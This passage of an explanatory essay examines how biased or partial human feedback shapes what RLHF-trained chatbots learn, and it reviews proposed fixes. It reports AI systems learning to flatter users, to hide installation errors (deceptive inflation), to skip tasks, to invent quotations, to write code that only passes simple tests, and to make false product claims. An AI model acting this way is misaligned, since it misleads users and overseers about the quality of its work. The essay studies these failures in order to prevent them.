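The average gap is a poor guide under stronger optimisation, because the highest-scoring answers matter most. In the example with the grovelling answers, the average gap is −0.09, and endorsement falls very slightly at λ = 0.05. But it rises from 30% to 37% at λ = 1 and to 66% at λ = 4, because training removes the grovelling answers and keeps the endorsing answers that raters liked. A developer who checked only the average gap, or only a lightly trained version, would have expected endorsement to fall.

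A developer can also leave the chatbot's training alone, have it write N answers to each question, and show the user the one with the highest reward. For this method, called best-of-N, the change in a behaviour's frequency is

N × Cov(behaviour, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking matters here. If every endorsing answer scored above every correction, even by 0.01, the chance that the top answer endorsed the belief would be 1 − 0.7^N. That is 76% with four answers and 97% with ten.

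### How common reward gaps are

Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such gaps. They took standard factual questions and added either a hint of a wrong belief or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each question, they generated 64 answers with instructions to side with the user and 64 with instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers.

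On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that sided with the user had the higher average reward. On the rest, the reward models favoured the accurate answers, so they had not learned a general preference for agreement. The team then applied best-of-N to answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, the chatbot sided with the user more often on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average reward and less often on the others, as the theory predicts. The chatbot also sided with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it.

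The instructions may have changed more than whether the answers agreed with the user, since an answer written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and the experiment did not control for tone or length. The largest of the three reward models had about 7 billion parameters. Companies often use much larger ones, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for commercial chatbots.

### A penalty for agreement

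Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from making endorsement more common is

(1/λ) × ln(m₁/m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(λ × reward) over endorsing answers and m₀ is the same average over corrections. (If this is negative, no penalty is needed.) Of all the policies that endorse the belief no more often than the base policy does, the one this penalty produces is the closest to ordinary RLHF, so it disturbs the other results of training as little as possible.

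In the muscle example, the penalty is 0.5 at every λ, and it returns endorsement to 30%. That prevents the damage, but accurate labels would have lowered endorsement further, to 14% at λ = 1 and less than 1% at λ = 4. Reaching those figures would take a penalty of 1.5, the full size of the bias. That number can't be inferred from the labels, because all we can learn from them is that the bias exceeds the difference in payoff by 0.5.

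The penalty also requires a program that can identify false beliefs, and answers that endorse them, during training. This is hard when a user only implies a belief or an answer endorses it by omission. Any endorsement the program misses keeps its extra reward, so training will favour it. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would take too much computation, and a single penalty for all of them guarantees only that endorsement does not rise on average. Papadatos and Freedman showed in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduces sycophancy under best-of-N. Nobody has yet shown that the minimal penalty keeps more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

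### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters who can't see everything the system did can mislead a learner even if they don't favor flattery. For example, a user who asks an assistant to install software may see only a log of messages. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model raters who infer what happened from such a record and choose the result they believe is better. Ordinary RLHF then learns how good the work looks to the rater.

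Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 4, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and a failure with the message hidden is worth −3, because the user discovers the problem later. Not trying is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried, and so estimates the payoff at 0.2 × −3 + 0.8 × 0 = −0.6.

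| What the assistant does | Actual payoff | Payoff as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any error | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Does not try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Training would stop teaching this only if the rater suspected a hidden failure behind more than two thirds of empty logs.

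Suspicious raters cause the opposite problem. Suppose another installation almost always works and normally leaves no message when it succeeds. A silent success is worth 4, and a success with a long log is worth 3 because the log is tedious to read. A rater who sees an empty log thinks it equally likely that the assistant installed the software or skipped the job, and so values the result at 2. Training then teaches the assistant to produce the long log. This is overjustification, in which the system gives up some payoff to avoid looking worse than it is.

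The user wants the assistant to install the software quietly, but it won't learn to do so however much the rater trusts empty logs. A rater who thinks an empty log means success 90% of the time values it at 3.6, more than the long log. But skipping the job also leaves an empty log, with no risk of a visible error, so the assistant learns to skip the job.

Lang and colleagues prove that every failure of this kind involves at least one of the two problems, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The reason is simple accounting:

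apparent payoff = actual payoff + average overestimate − average underestimate

If training picks a policy that looks better to raters than the truly best policy but is actually worse, raters must overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than they do the best policy. The same result applies to direct preference optimisation.

Giving the learner information about what raters can see and believe helps in some cases. In four simulated versions of these tasks, an ordinary learner never found the best policy, while a learner given the rater's beliefs found it in three, once partly by luck. It failed in the fourth, where a successful installation left the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages. The rater's choices therefore revealed only an average value for the two kinds of installation, and the learner could wrongly assign a high payoff to switching the messages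 off.

### Higher approval without better answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a language model on human feedback makes people approve of its wrong answers. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Thirty-five people had up to three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them, and 10 students had up to ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements.

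After RLHF, approval rose by 6 or 9 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14 points on the programs, but correctness barely improved. People also became worse at spotting mistakes. When the reward model was trained on chatbot users' votes, they accepted 70% of wrong answers on the story task, up from 47%. The trained models invented quotations from the story and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people usually try but failed harder ones.

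A later examination of the code makes the story results much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training set-up cut the stories so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the story. The language model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not recognise a correct answer, so a persuasive argument was the main thing left to reward. In their rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

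When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming result still stands because they did not rerun that set-up, but it is in some doubt because the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

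Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source. That is true of some rating work, and Lang and colleagues analyse this situation. But it doesn't explain why the model answering the questions should also lack the story. The experiment shows what RLHF can do when nothing in training distinguishes true answers from false ones. The rerun suggests that RLHF can improve accuracy considerably if training provides that distinction.

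### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product involved GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

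The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had found such ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, as the flattery experiments also showed.

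A small change in reward weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and users' ratings score it 1 above. If the ratings make up 20% of the total reward, flattery scores 0.2 lower overall and training reduces it. At 40%, flattery scores 0.1 higher and training increases it. The two answers score equally when the ratings make up one third. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, so these figures are illustrative.

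Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. The results were good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because users seemed to like the update. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating that had been used in the training reward, so it was a poor way to discover that those ratings were misleading.

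OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account isolates the effect of the thumbs data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI reports that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. The episode is good evidence that a biased reward can get through testing at a large company, but weaker evidence about how much users' ratings contributed to the flattery.

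### How much damage a small error does

Every learner has a slightly wrong model of how people choose, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred payoff. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for learners that observe people's actions and infer the payoff that makes those actions most likely.

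In the worst case, a tiny error in the learner's model of how people choose makes its inference badly wrong. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner wants to know whether they prefer high or low numbers. They pick 0.7, so the learner infers that they prefer high ones. But suppose people with an extreme taste for low numbers are a billion times more likely than the learner assumes to pick a number in a minute interval around 0.7. If the interval is narrow enough, this quirk hardly affects their overall behaviour, so the learner's model is almost perfect. Yet a pick of 0.7 is strong evidence of a taste for low numbers. Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, some quirk of this kind exists for any set of observations, and that it can make the squared error in the inferred payoff more than half of the largest possible value.

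The construction is contrived, because the quirk has to sit exactly on the actions that the learner happened to see. Under a condition that excludes such quirks, the team proves a reassuring bound:

average squared error in the payoff ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average KL divergence between how the person really acts and how the learner assumes they act, in the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when action probabilities respond more sharply to the payoff. Roughly, the condition requires that making chocolate more rewarding never leads someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. When it holds, halving the error in the model halves the bound. Many ordinary biases seem to satisfy the condition, but the paper gives a simple navigation task that violates it, and warns that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could make a disastrous inference without knowing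 it.

They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that assumed they were experts would look for the pad in the wrong place. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as the team changed its model of the players from near-perfect pilots to something closer to the real ones.

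The bound limits the error in the inferred payoff, but not the change in behaviour when a system optimises that payoff. In a Bradley-Terry comparison, a bias of 0.1 shifts the learned gap by 0.1. If two kinds of answer have equal payoffs and the base policy gives the kind the bias favours 30% of the time, training at λ = 20 raises that share to 76%, because the result depends on the product of λ and the learned gap.

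Such a large change in behaviour may lower the payoff very little. A bias of 0.1 reverses only pairs whose payoffs differ by less than 0.1, so each mistake loses less than that. Among many answers, picking the highest score instead of the highest payoff loses at most the difference between the largest and smallest bias. But raters compare only a sample of answers. If the bias is 0.1 for the mild compliments in the sample but 5 for some elaborate form of flattery, training may lead the system to use the elaborate form, and the small bias in the data doesn't show how much harm that would do.

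### Biases that the learner knows about

In the simulations in *Human irrationality*, a learner that modelled biased people as noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right kind of bias helped a great deal, even with the wrong strength. For example, a learner that modelled people as short-sighted did better than one that modelled only noise, even if it used the wrong formula for short-sightedness.

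A bias that the learner models correctly can even be useful, as with the optimist near the dangerous hole. In another of the paper's simulations, a driver merging into traffic has one of four sets of preferences, which differ in how much the driver values speed and other things. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way under all four, so the learner gains only 0.3% of the information it needs to tell them apart. A driver who plans three steps ahead merges normally in most cases but leaves the road to overtake if they value speed enough, so the learner gains about 50% of that information.

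Every kind of bias the paper tested, except a model of how people perceive gains and losses, made choices more informative than rational ones at some strength. The choices came from simulated people whose biases the learner knew exactly or nearly so. A developer who knows that raters like agreement, but not how much, can't get this benefit.

### When biased labels do no harm

If a bias is equal for every answer the system might give to a question, it cancels in training, just as it does in a single comparison. Opposite biases in different raters can also cancel, but only if their effects on the log odds balance for that question.

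Weak optimisation and a base policy that rarely shows the behaviour both reduce the harm without removing it. With a reward gap of 0.5, the frequency of the behaviour after training is:

| Frequency in the base policy | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 31% | 41% | 76% | 98% |
| 1% | 1.05% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 60% |
| 0.01% | 0.011% | 0.016% | 0.074% | 1.5% |

If the base policy never endorses a belief, perhaps because it reliably gives the right answer, training has no endorsements to amplify. But a behaviour that appears in 1% of answers can become the usual response at λ = 10, and a developer who samples a few dozen answers before training may miss it.

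Keeping λ low also limits the improvement from accurate labels. In the muscle example, training at λ = 0.1 with unbiased raters would reduce endorsement of the false belief only from 30% to 28%.

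## Ways to get better evidence of payoff

Weak optimisation limits the damage from biased labels but does not make the labels less biased. A developer who wants the full benefit of training needs choices that follow payoff more closely, or evidence other than choices. Researchers have proposed several methods, each addressing a different fault in the data.

### Asking after the outcome

A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it, but none does. If the chatbot says so, the customer buys nothing, for a payoff of 0. If it falsely claims that one model qualifies, the customer buys it expecting a payoff of 1 but gets −1. A person who compares the two conversations before delivery will prefer the dishonest one σ(1) = 73% of the time. After delivery, the same person will be comparing payoffs of 0 and −1, and will prefer the honest one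 73% of the time.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) distinguishes foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the payoff a person expects, given what they believe at the end of a conversation with a chatbot. The chatbot can raise it by making those beliefs too optimistic. Hindsight value is the payoff predicted by a model of the world that hasn't seen the conversation. A lie can still change what a customer buys, but not the model's estimate of how good that purchase is.

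Real outcomes take time, and giving people bad advice to see what happens is hard to justify. The team therefore simulated the outcomes by having a large language model play a customer who talked to two shops' chatbots and decided what to buy. The model was then told whether the purchase met the customer's requirement, and it chose one shop over the other. The team trained smaller chatbots on 10,000 of these comparisons. They measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable item, and, for a suitable item, the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid.

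One chatbot reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 with feedback collected before the outcome, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. Collecting feedback after the outcome lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. This method still worked when the small chatbot's own model simulated the outcomes, with a utility of 0.12.

The team then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned one chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

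| | Trained on feedback before the outcome | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost the same, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better chatbot.

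The shopping task was artificial. Participants pretended to want what the researchers told them to, spent no money and finished in about five minutes. They also had no way to check the chatbot's claims before rating it, the condition in which early feedback should be least reliable. The result is good evidence that people revise their ratings when they discover a factual error, but weaker evidence about advice whose results are disputed or slow to arrive.

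Even in this task, hindsight missed some failures, because buyers learned only about the item they had bought. In one simulated case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. The team scored this purchase at 770/950 = 0.81 instead of 1, but the customer could not find out about the cheaper model.

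Late consequences are also easy to miss. Suppose each step into the future counts for 0.9 of the step before it. Liang and colleagues show that after N steps, the estimated difference between two chatbots can be wrong by up to

0.9^(N+1) / (1 − 0.9)

times the largest possible difference in reward at a single step. That is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A day may be long enough to judge a television, but someone who took a chatbot's advice to change career may need years.

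Simulating outcomes is faster than waiting for them, but the results depend on the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulator's predictions, because what it says doesn't affect them. But if the simulator consistently makes the same mistake, such as wrongly predicting that extended warranties pay for themselves, training will favour chatbots that sell warranties.

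Asking later also works only if people recognise a bad outcome. Faulty memory can prevent this, as in the cold-water experiment, and so can a false belief. Claude users who still believed a conspiracy theory after acting on it would probably have rated Claude well in hindsight too.

### Discounting suspect choices

If some choices are unreliable, a learner might keep only the conclusions that all of a person's choices support. Bernheim and Rangel built a theory of welfare on this idea in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Roughly, a person unambiguously chooses x over y if they never choose y when x is available.

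In the morning, the man who watches videos at night would choose sleep over an extra hour of videos, but at eleven at night he chooses the extra hour, so the theory doesn't rank the two. But if he never chooses to stay up until dawn when sleep or the extra hour is available, the theory ranks both above staying up until dawn. Under weak assumptions, such rankings are never circular. Bernheim and Rangel also show that no other criterion can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices.

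A rule that ranks one option above another only if the second is never chosen over the first is hard to use in preference learning, because noisy choosers pick every option occasionally. A learner could instead require the first option to win a majority of choices under every condition. If raters prefer an accurate medical answer when they have time to check it but prefer another answer when they skim, the learner would leave the pair unranked. That seems better than confidently ranking the pair in the wrong order, although a chatbot still has to give one of the two answers.

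The theory also can't detect a bias that is always present. If people overrate flattery at every hour and under every instruction, they always choose the flattering answer, and the theory ranks it as unambiguously better. To go further, someone has to decide that certain choices shouldn't count, such as those made after midnight. Bernheim and Rangel leave room for this in what they call "principled refinements".

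Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give that decision to a language model. Their best-known example of a bias is the Linda problem. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For each label, a language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias of this kind. The learner then sets the label's choice precision to

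β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which precision falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a label with D = 0.1 gets a precision of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

Suppose three labels out of four favour the biased answer. At a fixed precision of 1, the learner scores that answer higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. When precision varies, the answers' ranking depends on the number of labels on each side multiplied by their precision. If the three suspect labels each have a precision of 0.02 and the fourth has 0.98, the biased side totals 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 against 0.98, so the correct answer scores higher. This holds whenever the suspect labels have less than a third of the precision of the other label.

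Precision normally applies to a whole comparison, and lowering it that way would still leave the biased answer ranked first. This method instead makes precision depend on which answer the person chose. It is easier to understand as a way of giving suspect votes less weight than as a model of how people choose.

Horter and colleagues tested variable precision on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. They constructed the labels so that three quarters favoured the biased answer. A language model trained on these labels at fixed precision answered correctly about 1.7% of the time, down from 42.4% before this training. With variable precision, it reached 67.6%, and it still reached 53.5% when five out of six labels favoured the biased answer.

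The results depended heavily on how reliably the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases that it detected more than 85% of the time, the new method beat fixed precision by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The team also used 20 examples of each bias with known answers to reverse the judge's verdicts where they were consistently wrong.

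Every question in the test had a correct answer, and a developer who knows the answers can train on them directly. The method would be more useful for correcting raters' bias toward flattery or an attractive layout, where there is no answer key. But the judge may share that bias, since language models often give even more credit for headings and bullet points than people do. Like the penalty for agreement, this method corrects only what its detector can find.

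### Changing the question

A developer can also try to collect choices that are better evidence of payoff. In the delivery game, for instance, the right way to interpret a choice depends on whether people judge clips by total reward or by regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the learner's assumption without changing what people valued.

Showing people each clip's total reward or regret worked well. In groups of about 40, people who saw one of these numbers chose in accordance with it more often than people who saw neither. A developer couldn't do this, because calculating either number requires the rewards that preference learning is meant to infer.

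Teaching people to make the calculation themselves also worked, in groups of ten. When the researchers then moved them to an unfamiliar spaceship game, training in total reward carried over but training in regret did not. Regret is harder to calculate, and participants trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people were also already judging mostly by regret, which left less room for improvement.

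Rewording the question is the easiest change, and it had the smallest effect. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had better immediate outcomes moved people significantly toward total reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them only slightly toward regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, a question meant to make people think about expected outcomes moved them significantly toward regret instead. Each group had only nine or ten people, so the effect sizes are uncertain, but the last result suggests that a new question may not have the effect its author intended.

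Making people's choices fit the learner's model better doesn't guarantee better learning. People trained to judge by total reward did so faithfully, yet the rewards learned from their choices produced worse driving than those learned from untrained people's choices. The researchers attribute this to total reward itself, which can leave the best behaviour undetermined.

For chatbots, the distinction between total reward and regret mostly disappears, because raters usually judge a single answer instead of a sequence of actions. The wording of the question could still matter. A developer might ask "Which answer would you act on?" or "Which answer would a doctor approve of?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" The delivery experiments don't show whether this would help, and no wording will help a rater who lacks the time or knowledge to answer. Telling raters what their labels are for may also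 change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that people who know they are training a system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should have.

### Asking for reasons

A click shows which option a person chose but not which feature made them choose it. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must learn to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one is blue, and the person always prefers the robot to pick up the large one.

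Suppose the learner's score is a × size + b × redness, with both features equal to 1 for the large red box and 0 for the small blue one. The learner can then estimate only the sum a + b from the comparisons. If the sum is 2, it might estimate a = 2 and b = 0, which is right, or a = 0 and b = 2, which would make the robot prefer a small red box to a large blue one. More comparisons of the same kind can't distinguish these two solutions.

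To solve this, the researchers attach a reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the learner represents the robot's behaviour. The learner splits each representation into a part along that direction and a remainder. Training requires the first part to explain the choice. The stricter version of the method also requires the remainder to score the same for both options. In the example, this forces b to be zero.

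In a simulation, the team trained reward models on two tasks, picking up the larger of two cubes and placing it. The larger cube was always red in one task and always blue in the other, and the team swapped the colours after training. Without reasons, the model predicted the right preference 60% of the time for picking up and 82% for placing. With reasons, the figures were 82% and 94%. When the model worked from camera images, reasons raised accuracy on picking up from 17%, much worse than guessing, to 71%. Reasons also helped when only a quarter of the comparisons had them. Training the model to predict the reason as well as the choice, without splitting the representation, hardly helped, giving 62% for picking up in the first test.

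A program wrote all of these reasons, and they were true. People are less reliable, like the participants who mistook a flattering chatbot for an objective one. If a rater prefers an answer because it agrees with them but says it is "more balanced", they teach the learner that agreement is a form of balance.

Even so, a false reason can be more useful than a click with no reason, because someone can check it. If a rater chooses the response that recommends butter for a burn because it is "more accurate", a doctor can see that the reason is false and the developer can remove the label.

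### Randomising and recording the context

Different kinds of questions may come from different people. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example in which medical experts ask about specialised topics more often than other users do, and also like answers full of technical terms.

Suppose experts prefer the technical answer 80% of the time and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time, whatever the topic. If experts ask 90% of the specialised questions and 10% of the ordinary ones, the technical answer wins

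specialised questions: 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%

ordinary questions: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

A learner without information about who is asking will infer that specialised topics call for technical language. A patient who asks about their newly diagnosed rare disease will then get an answer written for a doctor. If the developer assigned questions at random to a group that was half experts, the technical answer would win 55% of the time on both kinds of question, and topic would no longer falsely appear to affect which answer wins.

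Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call randomised assignment the gold standard. Its drawback is that raters then judge answers to other people's questions, so they have to guess what the asker hoped to learn, as OpenAI's contractors did.

The alternative is to let people ask their own questions and record who they are or what they want. This works only if the data contain enough unusual combinations, such as patients who ask specialised questions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with a version of Anthropic's dataset in which some labellers cared about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. They told the reward models which aim each labeller had. When labellers with a given aim saw only one type of question, every model did badly on the missing combinations, with just under 55% accuracy. Accuracy improved as more of those combinations were added to the training data. It improved further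 when the model scored the two aims separately and learned to describe answers in a way that didn't reveal the labeller's aim.

Features of the answers can be correlated in the same way. In another test, the true reward gave a weight of one quarter to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. On answers where the two qualities tended to conflict, the reward models' accuracy was 64.5% if the qualities had been uncorrelated in training and 57.8% if their correlation had been 0.9. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data in which such features vary independently. That would mean including answers that are truthful but ignore the instructions, and answers that follow the instructions but are untruthful.

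These methods identify what causes people to choose an answer, but that cause may be a bias. If a developer randomly makes some answers warmer and finds that warmth adds 1.5 to the decision score, the experiment has measured the effect of warmth correctly. But the developer can't tell from it how much of the 1.5 reflects warmth that people are glad to have and how much is credit the answer doesn't deserve.

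### Judging by a standard

The remaining proposal is to stop treating labels as preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its role, and that people affected by the system should negotiate those standards. On this view, a tutor that gives a pupil the answers is a bad tutor even if the pupil likes being given them.

The paper observes that developers already work this way to some extent. When OpenAI asked contractors which answer was more truthful, it was asking them to apply a standard, not to report their own tastes. The mistake is to describe the resulting labels as a record of what people prefer. If a label is a judgement about medical accuracy, for example, a doctor's label should count for more than a layman's, and a developer can correct a wrong label without claiming to know anyone's desires better than they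 do.

The proposed standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values. When someone faces a choice between options that seem impossible to compare, it helps them understand the options and leaves the decision to them. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, lets those values change without manipulating them, and may refuse to help the person harm others. Bradley-Terry scores can't represent options as incomparable, so an assistant trained only to maximise such a score would always favour one option.

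Standards also affect whose judgement a developer should collect. The paper gives the example of a chatbot that can write stories copied from copyrighted work. Most users might say they would enjoy the stories, but their enjoyment is poor evidence about whether the chatbot should write them. Copyright holders might reasonably have a veto. For judgements about harmful content, a developer might give more weight to the people the content would hurt, partly because they tend to know more about the harm.

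Companies have begun to write down their standards. In Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI method, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. A written standard lets outsiders object to a particular rule, which is difficult when the rule exists only as a pattern in a large set of preference judgments.

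Writing a rule doesn't ensure that training follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. A person or a model still has to judge whether each answer follows the rule, and raters who skim will be misled by layout and confidence whether they are asked which answer they prefer or which is accurate. A written rule does make these errors easier to recognise, because reviewers can check the labels against it.

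### Who decides which choices count

All of these methods require someone to make decisions for the user. A developer decides how long after a purchase to ask for a rating, which biases the judge should look for, how to word the question and what a good assistant does. If the developer is mistaken or has different tastes from the user, they will train the system to pursue their own idea of a good life while treating it as the user's.

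Economists have had this argument too. When people choose inconsistently, many economists treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this practice in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it imagines a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that makes errors, and that economists assume this agent is rational without explaining how its mind would work.

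For the bidder whose offers for milk chocolate rose and fell with a random number, a purifier would remove the number's effect and look for the true value underneath, but that value may not exist. Without the number, the bidder might be influenced by the price of the next item or by what they paid last week, and no offer would be free of such influences. If a learner estimates the true value at €40, that estimate may not match any value the bidder has.

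Thoma (2020), discussing Sugden's work, explains that economists show humility about what is good for people when they rely on people's own choices. That humility is hard to keep when the choices conflict and economists have to pick between them.

One reply is that purification doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which is roughly about how people reason, from structural rationality, which is about whether their attitudes fit together. If a man ranks sleep above videos, knows he can't have both and picks the videos, his attitudes don't fit together, and we can say so without supposing that he has a more rational agent inside him. This answers the psychological objection but leaves a practical one. Going to bed or admitting that he likes videos more would make him consistent, so consistency alone doesn't favour either.

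Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* is more cautious. It defines welfare directly by what people choose, so it makes no claims about hidden objectives that nobody can verify. The drawback is that it leaves options unranked where a person's choices conflict.

Others accept that outsiders must sometimes judge, and ask for evidence that a particular choice is unreliable. Hausman's three conditions ask for this, and Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. Horter and colleagues concede that letting a language model overrule explicit feedback risks paternalism, but say they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found people to be less rational. This defence is strong for the Linda problem, where the majority's answer is mathematically impossible, but weaker for many real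 labels, since no experiment can establish how much comfort a grieving person ought to want from a chatbot.

The objection also has more force against some repairs than others. The customer asked for 8K resolution and the television didn't have it, so training a chatbot on their later rating follows their own wishes with better information. Discounting a contractor's label on a stranger's medical question is closer to checking an employee's work than to paternalism, because the contractor isn't choosing how to live. Paternalism becomes a serious charge when a user knows the facts and wants a flattering answer for themselves, but the developer trains the chatbot to withhold it.

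For such cases Sugden would prefer to give people more opportunity to choose, rather than work out what they would want if they were rational. A chatbot could offer a setting for blunt or gentle answers, and a video app could let users set their own limits, as participants in the digital addiction experiment did. This leaves more of the decision with the user, but the developer still has to decide when a changed setting takes effect. If someone chooses blunt answers on Monday and switches to gentle ones during a quarrel on Friday night, the change could apply at once or the next morning.
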